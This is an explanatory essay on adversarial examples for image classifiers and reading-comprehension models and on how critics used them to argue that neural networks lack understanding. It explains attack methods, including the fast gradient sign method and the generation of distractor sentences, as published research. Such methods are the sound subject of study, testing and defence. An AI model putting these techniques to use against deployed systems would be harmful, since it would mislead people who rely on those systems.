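# Adversarial examples in the argument over whether neural networks understand

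## What adversarial examples are and what "understanding" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, usually while people still read it correctly. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint to notice. They fool neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Researchers described such photographs for modern image-recognition networks in 2013, and the photographs soon became evidence in an argument about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Critics took them as a sign that the networks do not understand what they classify, and that machine intelligence needs other methods. Proponents answered that the photographs show something narrower. To judge between the two sides, we need to know how such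 images arise and what each side means by "understand", since they use the word in at least four ways.

### From pixels to labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The simplest classifier has a separate list of weights for each label. It multiplies each number in the grid by the matching weight, adds up the products to get a score for that label, and picks the label with the highest score. *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture (Krishna, 2026), works through a toy case with four pixels and three labels. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The products add up to −97.9, and adding a constant of 1.1 gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog score is 437.9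 and the ship score is about 61, so the classifier answers "dog" without any step in the calculation that refers to fur or ears.

A classifier of this kind is linear, meaning that raising a pixel by one unit changes a score by the same amount whatever the other pixels are. A deep network stacks weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. GoogLeNet, the network that *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced, takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs scores for 1,000 labels. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which researchers call confidences. A confidence of 99% means that one score is far ahead of the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the network is right 99 times in 100 on such images.

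A network learns its weights through training. People supply a large set of correctly labeled images, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Researchers then count the network's errors on test images not used in training. Two image collections appear repeatedly below: MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.3 million photographs under 1,000 labels.

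### Altered photographs and meaningless images

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the altered photographs in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to its pixels, the perturbation, that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one display, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", though the pictures looked unchanged to a human viewer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi highlighted a comparison on handwritten digits in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Perturbations with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while larger random noise left it at 51%. So the structure of the perturbation mattered more than its size. The altered images also caused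 errors in networks with other designs or other training data, much more often than random noise did, so the quirks of a single network are unlikely to explain the effect.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a network labels with high confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm that mutated images at random and kept, for each label, the image with the highest confidence so far. In one version, every pixel varied independently, starting from random static. In another, a small formula-like network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured symmetry and repeated patterns. They also used gradient ascent, which starts from a nearly blank image and nudges all the pixels at once to raise the confidence.

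On MNIST, static-like images reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations, though they contained nothing a person would call a digit. On ImageNet, the static-like images had a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although 45 labels reached 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. The team had hoped the pictures would be recognisable and had not set out to fool the networks.

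The patterned images also had some features of the objects named by their labels. The "starfish" picture has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white, which a viewer can pick out once told the label. Many pictures repeat one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects. Their main explanation for the high confidence is that this type of classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between labels. The region on the "starfish" side of a boundary may be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy, so a picture deep inside that region can score very high without resembling any of them. They suggested that a model that also estimated how probable an image was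 might discount such pictures, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet.

Shalizi presented the two results as mirror images. A change that people cannot detect drastically alters the network's label, while a change that makes a picture unrecognisable to people can leave the label the same. Both happen with networks that score well on ordinary test images. The networks' boundaries between categories differ from people's.

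### Why tiny changes add up

Early guesses put the blame on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or on overfitting, the learning of accidents in the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for the opposite cause: the networks are too linear. Their argument begins with a plain linear classifier. Write x for the list of inputs, w for the weights and η for the perturbation. The score of the altered image is then

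w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η,

so the perturbation moves the score by w · η. Suppose that no input may change by more than a small amount ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and to lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the effect grows in proportion to their number.

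Suppose a linear classifier has as many inputs as GoogLeNet (n = 150,528), its weights have an average size of m = 0.01, and each input can change by ε = 0.007. Changing one input moves the score by an average of only εm = 0.00007, but if every change pushes the score in the same direction, together they move it by about 10.5. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about εm√n, or 0.03. The aligned perturbation is nearly 400 times as effective, even though both perturbations change each input by the same amount. In a softmax, raising one label's score by 10.5 while the others stay fixed multiplies its confidence relative to any other label by more than 36,000. Raising it by 0.03 multiplies that relative confidence by only 1.03. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible random noise, yet misclassify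 it after a change too small to see.

A deep network has no single list of weights to align with. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the cost, which plays the same part for small changes. Their fast gradient sign method sets

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the training loss, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the step. The method needs a single backward pass through the network, a calculation that training repeats many times, whereas the search in the 2013 paper was slow and required a lot of computation.

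The standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two photographs look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so it was not simply detecting a faint gibbon laid over the panda.

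The success of such a crude method is some evidence that the linear explanation carries over to deep networks. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25 (a visible change that leaves the digits easy for people to read), a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%, and a deep network was fooled 89.4% of the time. The explanation also accounts for why one altered image fools many networks, since models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by passing a deep network's adversarial examples to two shallow models. On images that both it and the deep network got wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A model built on distances from stored points, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

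*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption that deep networks behave linearly around each image. A network whose only nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero is made up of many linear pieces, and the assumption implies that an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was significantly more nonlinear along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the assumption. The arithmetic of the linear case still holds, and the method still works, because it only needs many small changes to push in roughly the same direction.

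Linearity could also help explain fooling images. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so strange inputs should tend to get extreme scores. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, it gave some digit a confidence above 50% for 98.35% of them. They concluded that evolutionary search was a more complex method than necessary for producing fooling images, at least outside ImageNet.

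### Four senses of "understanding"

Goodfellow and colleagues ended their paper by doubting that models which label test data correctly "truly understand" their tasks. They did not define the phrase, and few who took up the argument did. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed a heated dispute, also without a shared definition, over whether systems trained on text understand language "in any humanlike sense". Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that such disputes often depend more on philosophical assumptions about what understanding requires than on facts about the systems. Four requirements come up repeatedly, and adversarial examples are much more relevant to some than to others.

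On the behavioural view, a system understands a task if it performs it reliably across varied cases, whatever its inner workings. An image that fools the system is therefore direct evidence against understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a framework built from questions, answers and explanations, describes the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis as arguing this way about language models, using meticulous lists of telltale mistakes. How much a mistake counts depends on which cases belong on the test. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones, but someone who cares only about ordinary digits has little reason to worry about the second figure. The altered digits do show a lack of robustness, the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when inputs are altered or unfamiliar. Understanding in this sense also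 comes in degrees, as Timothy Nguyen stresses, so an image that fools a system can lower the estimate of how much it understands without reducing it to zero.

A second group in the debate holds that understanding requires having the right concept. A system without it might still apply the word "panda" to all the right photographs because it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies pandas. Shalizi recalls an apocryphal story about a network that was supposed to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had learned about parking lots instead. Goodfellow and colleagues had concepts in mind when they compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village. Adversarial images are only indirect evidence about whether a network has the right concept. They show that it applies a label differently from people in certain cases. The network may lack the concept, have it and misapply it,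 or have a different concept that is sound in its own way, and the images alone are not enough to determine which.

Others mean a grasp of causes and of how things are connected. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a formal version. A model that has learned only correlations captures P(p | X = x), the probability of a property p given that one observes X to have the value x. Causal understanding would require P(p | do(X = x)), the probability of p when someone sets X to x. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. An adversarial perturbation is also an intervention. It sets the pixels to new values, and the label changes even though the animal in the picture does not. So the label depends on patterns that don't determine whether the picture shows a panda. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), by Chalupka,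 Perona and Eberhardt, proposed to define the relevant features of an image by such interventions, and Shalizi considered this a sound way, in principle, to restrict a learning system to the features that matter. Fooling a classifier does not test its grasp of causes in the wider world, such as what a panda eats or what would happen if the branch under it broke, because a classifier with 1,000 labels cannot answer such questions at all.

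The remaining sense is grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) traces the problem to Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper, which drew on John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary and instructions for matching incoming characters to outgoing ones. The answers may look perfect from outside, but the person understands none of them. Some theorists hold that only perception and action in the world can supply grounding. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that symbols need consistent, causal ties to things outside themselves, but that the system using them doesn't need a body.

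An image classifier has at least a weak tie of this sort, because its label "panda" depends on photographs of pandas. An adversarial example shows where that tie fails, and someone who thinks grounding requires consistency can count this against the classifier. The example hardly matters to those who require experience. They would say that even a classifier no perturbation could fool has no experience of pandas, and so is in no better position than the person in the room.

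## How critics argued from fooled images to a lack of understanding

Between 2014 and 2022, critics of deep learning used adversarial examples and fooling images to argue four things: that the networks have learned the wrong concepts, that observers credit the networks with more than they have learned, that the networks lack the bodily experience behind human understanding, and that people should not trust them. Several of the texts contain more than one of these arguments, sometimes within a paragraph, and some of the arguments depend on the images much more than others do.

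### The Potemkin village

An early press report, KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), was about stability rather than understanding. Ran Bi, a data science student, wrote that researchers had found the flaw in almost every deep neural network. People had expected a small change in a picture to make only a small change in a network's output. Bi imagined the same blind spots in police, security and banking systems, and wondered whether such images might exist for the human brain too. The only remedy Bi mentioned was mixing adversarial examples into the training set, which came from the original experiments.

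Goodfellow and colleagues moved the discussion to concepts at the end of the same year. Two of the three had also signed the 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues reported the altered photographs. A Potemkin village is a row of painted fronts that looks like a real village from the road. Classifiers had built something of the kind, they wrote, because even those with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". The fronts hold up on naturally occurring images and fail on images that would almost never occur by themselves. In steps, this argument from the wrong concept is:

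1. A system that labels pictures by the right concept gives the same label to two pictures that do not differ in anything the concept depends on.
2. The panda photograph and its adversarial counterpart do not differ in anything that makes a picture a picture of a panda.
3. The network labels one "panda" and the other "gibbon".
4. So the network does not label pictures by the concept of a panda, and its agreement with people on ordinary photographs has some other source.

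The second premise is hard to dispute, because the change is too faint to see. The first is more doubtful, since a person can have a concept and still misapply it. Goodfellow and colleagues also had a narrower complaint about engineers using the internal features of image networks to measure how alike two pictures look. If two pictures look identical to people but very different by that measure, then the measure does not match what people see.

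Goodfellow and colleagues did not mean this as a case against deep learning. They pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same flaw, and they called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists small perturbations. Their remedy was adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Later critics adopted the comparison to a Potemkin village but doubted that the networks could be repaired as Goodfellow and colleagues expected.

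### Chollet's appeal to the body

François Chollet, a Google engineer and the creator of the Keras software library, argued in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that deep learning models have no understanding of their input, "at least not in any human sense". He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like the many small movements that uncrumple a ball of paper. He warned that people readily project beliefs and intentions onto things, and that even a smiley face drawn on a rock makes it seem happy. A program that captions photographs likewise appears to understand them, he argued, until a slightly unusual photograph produces an absurd caption. His clearest case was the panda that a network labels a gibbon, which he took as evidence that the models are brittle and that they map pictures to labels very differently from human perception.

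Chollet's reasons for this conclusion, however, concern bodies. He argues that human understanding of images, sounds and language rests on sensorimotor experience, which comes from moving about in the world and sensing the results. Machine learning models lack this experience, so they cannot understand their inputs in a way that people could relate to. This argument does not depend on the panda. It would apply equally to a network that no perturbation could fool, because that network would lack a body just as GoogLeNet does. At most, the panda error is a symptom that missing experience might explain. The arithmetic of many small aligned changes also explains it, at least in the linear case, without any reference to bodies.

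Chollet's second argument in the post concerns generalization, meaning performance on new cases. Deep networks are capable of what he called local generalization, which means coping with inputs very close to their training data. People are capable of "extreme generalization", because they can reason about situations they have never met. To find the right settings for a moon rocket, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. As a remedy for this limitation, Chollet proposed systems that learn reusable computer programs, which would give them a means of abstraction. Such systems would still have no sensorimotor experience, so the remedy does not address the argument about bodies. He also predicted that deep learning would be incapable of ordinary programming however much data it received, but later systems proved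 him wrong.

### Marcus on giving too much credit

The psychologist Gary Marcus raised ten concerns about deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). One is overattribution, which means crediting a system with a concept or ability richer than the one that explains its behaviour. The concern draws on comparative psychology, where researchers have long had to decide how much to read into clever behaviour by animals. Marcus's main example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In one of these games, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A widely shared video caption said that after 240 minutes of training the program "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique.

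Marcus replied that the program had not learned this and did not really understand what a tunnel or a wall is. He cited tests by researchers at the company Vicarious, who made small changes to Breakout, such as moving the paddle to a different height or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. A newer and more efficient program than the one in the video failed on these versions. Marcus inferred that such programs learn what to do in particular scenes, which looks like an understanding of walls only while the scenes stay the same.

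This argument differs from the Potemkin village argument because it starts from the standard of evidence for crediting a system with a concept. Success at a task meets that standard only if nothing simpler explains the success. A collection of responses to familiar scenes would explain both winning at ordinary Breakout and losing at the altered version, whereas a concept of a wall would not easily explain the losses. We should therefore credit the program with the responses but not the concept. The altered games support this modest conclusion well. Marcus's stronger claim, that the program lacks the concept, also requires that a player who had it could not have failed for some other reason.

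Marcus found a parallel in reading programs, which Jia and Liang tested in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They used a standard test in which a program reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by picking out words from the paragraph. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

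Making these sentences takes four steps. A program first alters the question by swapping names, numbers and adjectives for similar ones or opposites, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television. It then chooses a fake answer of the right type, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question into a statement. Finally, paid workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Jia and Liang used whichever remaining version made the tested model do worst. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of a model's answer and those of the right one. The average F1 score across sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%.

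People did much better than the models on the altered paragraphs, though they also lost 13 points when scored on the worst of several cases, mostly through ordinary slips. Jia and Liang therefore ran a fairer comparison, with one approved sentence picked at random and no access to the model. People then lost only 3.4 points, from 92.6% to 89.2%, while the sixteen models averaged about 47%. Most of the drop in the models' scores therefore didn't depend on searching for a model's weak points. The weakness was also not confined to deep learning, although Marcus presented it as a limit of deep learning. One of the sixteen models was a logistic regression, which has no deep network, and its score fell by more than half, from 50.4% to 23.2%.

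Jia and Liang also contrasted the reading models they tested with fooled image classifiers, a point the critics seldom repeated. The classifiers are too sensitive and treat pictures with the same meaning as different, while the reading models were too stable and treated sentences with different meanings as equivalent. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words, so a model that mainly matches words will confuse them. Both failures are consistent with the claim that the systems do not understand, but that claim alone does not predict which error a system will make. Jia and Liang proposed that researchers routinely test reading programs on altered paragraphs, so that a program could no longer score well by matching words, and they released their code and data for this purpose.

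Later in the paper, Marcus argued separately that the answers of deep learning systems "often cannot be fully trusted". His examples included yellow and black stripes that a network labelled as a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers that a captioning program described as a well-stocked refrigerator, defaced stop signs that a network mistook for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled as a rifle. He also cited a British police system that had trouble telling nudes from sand dunes. He attributed both the vulnerability to fooling and the failures at transfer to networks doing well close to their training data but breaking down further away. In a 1997 experiment that illustrates this idea, he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, but showed them only even numbers in binary, which always end in 0. When they later received 15, they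 answered 14.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which programs apply explicit rules to variables, much as f = ma applies to any mass and acceleration. Deep networks would handle perception and the symbolic part would handle inference. He also recommended that researchers borrow from studies of how children learn and set harder tests, such as answering open questions about a video the system has never seen.

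### An elephant in the living room

Marcus's list mixes two kinds of evidence. In some cases, researchers searched for an input that would fool the network. In others, the network got something unfamiliar wrong without any search. A study from the summer of 2018 shows the difference. Reporters and critics often discussed it together with adversarial examples, although its authors were careful to separate the two.

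Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room, and moved it around. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it called the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and relabelled a chair as a couch. The team repeated this with randomly chosen pairs of photographs. When they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, one of the strongest detectors then available labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut.

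To measure how common this was, they slid objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes with those for the original picture. Under a loose criterion, which allowed the boxes to shift a good deal, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Under the strictest criterion, the figures were 75.6% and 22.4%, but that criterion also counts boxes that moved only slightly. Errors about objects that the elephant did not touch were the most striking result, and they were real but fairly uncommon.

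Rosenfeld and colleagues described their pictures as "of a somewhat opposite flavor" to adversarial examples. The change to each picture is large and easy to see, and the team tried many positions for the pasted object rather than optimizing the picture against a detector. They conceded that the pictures may lie outside the range of the training data, partly because a pasted object has unnaturally sharp edges and because elephants rarely appear beside books. But detectors also made errors when the team copied an object to another place in the same picture, so strange combinations of objects cannot be the whole cause.

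One of their tests suggests a more specific cause than a lack of understanding. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the team blanked out everything outside the box around the cat, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. When they then added random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The detector was combining features of the cat with features of its surroundings, because such systems collect information over rectangular areas. This is a design problem that an engineer could try to correct.

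Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* (2018) describes the study as having "the same spirit" as adversarial attacks, and in it Marcus calls the study a reminder that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep". John Tsotsos offered a narrower diagnosis in the same article. People who see something confusing look again and focus on the part they are unsure about, whereas most networks of the time passed information forward once and gave an answer. He proposed a network that can detect when it needs a second look.

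Researchers at Google designed the toaster patch, a small, garish picture that made classifiers overlook whatever else was in the scene, as Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* describes. Like the elephant, the patch is visible and sits beside the objects that the network gets wrong. Unlike the elephant, which was ordinary, the patch is a true adversarial example because the team computed its appearance to fool classifiers.

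| Case | What people changed | Did they search for an input that fools the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Panda labelled "gibbon" | Every pixel, very slightly | Yes |
| Toy turtle labelled "rifle" | The pattern on its surface | Yes |
| Stripes labelled "school bus" | The whole picture, which is artificial | Yes, for high confidence in a label |
| Distractor sentences | One added sentence | Yes in the main test, no in the random version |
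| Altered Breakout | Paddle height, an extra wall | No |
| Elephant in the living room | One pasted object | No, they scanned many positions |
| Parking sign described as a refrigerator | Nothing | No |

The argument from the wrong concept needs true adversarial examples, because only with these can one be confident that nothing relevant to the concept has changed. An unfamiliar input, such as a paddle at a new height, may require adjustment even from a player who has the concept of a wall. Unfamiliar inputs are better evidence for the charge of overattribution. They show that a system's skill is narrow in situations that could easily arise, and nobody can object that the experimenter searched for an abnormal case.

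Marcus's single explanation is that performance breaks down away from the training data. This fits the altered games and the odd numbers, but it fits adversarial examples badly if "away" means distance. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, random noise did less damage than smaller adversarial perturbations, so the more distant images were less harmful. "Away" could instead mean extremely improbable, as Goodfellow and colleagues held adversarial images to be, but a digit with random static is improbable too. Marcus would still have to explain why perturbations in certain directions are so much worse than others.

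### From fooled images to mistrust

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell centred her argument on trust. Her essay *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), first printed in The New York Times in November 2018, begins with everyday mistakes. Her phone transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man", and a translation program rendered the pig's pen as a pen for writing. She went on to the distractor sentences, the elephant and the altered games, and then to adversarial examples, which she called "even more worrisome" because a hacker can produce the errors on purpose. She separated adversarial examples from the other failures more carefully than Marcus did, but she attributed both to the programs' lack of any humanlike understanding of their inputs or outputs, which "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks".

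The simpler of the two arguments does not depend on any claim about understanding. People should rely on a system for important decisions only if they can tell roughly when it will fail. Deep networks fail after changes that seem trivial to people, and attackers can cause such failures deliberately. So people should not rely on them for important decisions, at least without other safeguards. The experiments are good reason to accept this conclusion, whatever one thinks about minds. Mitchell also claimed that the failures come from a lack of understanding, and that trustworthy systems will therefore need to understand. She recommended research on what underlies human common sense, on abstract concepts and on analogy, and less reliance on ever larger networks and data sets. She considered misplaced trust a greater danger than superintelligence.

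The claim that a lack of understanding causes these failures is much harder to establish than the advice about trust. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) summarizes three days of discussion among thirty researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in October 2018, a few weeks before the essay appeared. The organizers had asked whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether there is a defence that does not require humanlike understanding. The participants shared the intuition that something was missing, but they had no agreed definition of it. Instead, they listed things that accompany understanding in people and animals, such as innate knowledge of how objects behave, causal models, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and a body. Without a way to measure understanding independently of the failures, it is difficult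 to test whether its absence causes them. If engineers made a network robust to the attacks without giving it common sense, that would be evidence against the causal claim.

By 2019 the diagnosis was also common among leading figures in deep learning. *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool* (Heaven, 2019), a feature in Nature, treats it as something AI researchers already knew. It quotes Chollet as saying that "there are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". It also describes unaltered photographs that classifiers got wrong, including a mushroom labelled a pretzel and a dragonfly labelled a manhole cover. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the argument from the wrong concept by describing what people understand. He argued that a person still sees a lion in a doctored picture because the person has a model of lions in terms of ears, tail and mane,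 and so can disregard incidental details. In his view, knowing which features matter comes from a deep understanding of how the world is structured.

The remedies in the feature follow from these different diagnoses. Marcus again recommended hybrids of deep learning and explicit rules, while Chollet wanted networks that write their own algorithms. Bengio favoured agents that learn about causes by acting and experimenting in environments richer than a set of photographs. At Berkeley, a robot arm spent days picking up bowls, gloves and bottles, and then used objects it had not handled before to complete simple tasks. Chelsea Finn, who had worked on the project, said that someone who knew a sponge only from photographs would not really understand what it was for. The robot is relevant to Chollet's argument about bodies because it used deep learning to learn through physical contact. If networks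 fail because they lack such experience, the problem may be what they learn from rather than deep learning itself.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published their book *Rebooting AI* in the same year. The book shows the turtle labelled as a rifle and a baseball with foam on it that a network mistook for an espresso, according to the list of pictures on NYU's *Rebooting AI* page. In an interview in InfoQ's *Book Review Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis said that a self-driving car trained in one city may do badly in another, that a program trained to read black characters on white may fail on white characters on black, and that deep learning systems are also very susceptible to adversarial examples. According to Penguin Random House's *Rebooting AI* summary, the remedy is to give machines "common sense and deep understanding", which would produce an AI that people can trust in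 homes, cars and doctors' offices.

The difference between these inputs matters when deciding whether to trust a system. A carmaker can estimate the risk that a new city will confuse its car by driving it in many cities. Ordinary driving won't show how the car would respond to an adversarial sign, because such a sign appears only if somebody deliberately makes one.

### The philosophers' version

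Two later papers combined the images with general arguments that computers cannot understand anything. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, began with a Google network from 2012. A team had trained it on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and parts of it came to respond to cats and to human faces. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told an audience that the system had "invented these concepts" just by observing the world. Bishop answered with the adversarial examples, which appeared within a year. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled that same network, among others. Bishop wrote that when a network labels a van as an ostrich, people still see a van, because they understand what vans are and which features typically make something a van. The charge of overattribution is strong against Norvig's claim.

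Bishop's main thesis is that no computation understands anything. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, had proposed to cure the errors of deep learning by giving machines models of cause and effect, and Marcus and Davis had called for something similar. Bishop replied that this would not help. His first argument is Searle's Chinese Room, whose occupant could carry out the steps of any program, including a neural network or a causal model, and still understand nothing. Bishop acknowledged that a DeepMind team had already trained a network to solve problems with a causal structure, but he considered this irrelevant to whether any computation could amount to understanding. He proposed no technical remedy, and by his reasoning no purely computational one could exist.

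Bishop's main argument therefore does not depend on the turtle or the van. If engineers removed every adversarial example, the Chinese Room would be as strong or as weak as before. A reader who rejects the Chinese Room has only the images, which support the earlier and narrower conclusion that the networks did not have the concepts Norvig credited to them.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, tied the images more closely to philosophy. They distinguish syntax, the processing of signs by rules, from semantics, the grasp of what the signs mean. They argue that grasping a meaning requires a subject with an inner life who is aware of that meaning. Machines, they say, only process signs, and because no one has shown how meaning could arise from that alone, there is no reason to credit machines with understanding. They cite the panda image as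 empirical support, arguing that the network has learned "spurious correlations" and "does not understand the meaning of being a panda".

The example supports their argument less than they suggest. They describe the perturbation as white noise, which is random, but Goodfellow and colleagues had calculated it from the network's gradient. The example also comes from a 2014 image classifier, while their thesis extends to text and picture generators such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. None of the remedies that other critics proposed would satisfy them. In their view, adding symbols and labels to a network only adds more syntax, and a causal model represents causes without being aware of them. They do allow that some future machine might understand.

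Garrido-Merchán and Blanco also concede that engineers can train networks to resist the attacks, but add that these networks would still lack understanding because they would have no inner experience. This concession weakens their use of the panda example. If being fooled is evidence that a system doesn't understand, then resisting the attacks must be evidence that it does, even if only slight. To be consistent, they would have to accept a robust network as some evidence of understanding, or drop the panda example and base their case on inner experience alone.

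## Does a failure show that a capacity is missing?

Apart from Chollet's argument about bodies and Bishop's use of the Chinese Room, the critics' arguments about understanding all rely on inferring from a certain mistake that a system lacks the concept or ability its successes suggested. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy. They write about large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the reasoning is the same for image classifiers.

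Their example is a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has mastered arithmetic, and then learns that the student does no better than chance on tests from other instructors. That would be surprising if the student understood arithmetic, so the tutor looks for other explanations of the good marks. The student may have cheated, or may have memorised the answers to questions that the tutor kept reusing. For a model M and a capacity C, the reasoning is:

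1. If M has C, then M should perform robustly on any type of task for which C is enough.
2. M fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that M has C, because C no longer best explains M's successes.

The conclusion is only that confidence should be lower, so one capable system that fails does not refute the argument. How much lower depends on how often a system with C would fail anyway, which the word "should" in the first premise does not specify. The student example is more persuasive than the general argument because memorised answers explain both the good marks and the bad ones, and the student did badly for every other instructor. But the second premise requires only one failed task, and people who understand arithmetic sometimes fail a test because they are ill or misread a question. A critic therefore has to show that a missing capacity explains the failure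 better than an obstacle like these.

### Having a capacity and showing it

Cognitive scientists call the capacity a system has its competence, and what it does on a particular occasion its performance. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. An English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers who compared people with machines had mostly neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it.

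Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry, but poor control of their hands could explain this even if they know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Chimpanzees, similarly, might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are wrong for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed when he didn't need to speak, his failure was much better evidence that the capacity was missing.

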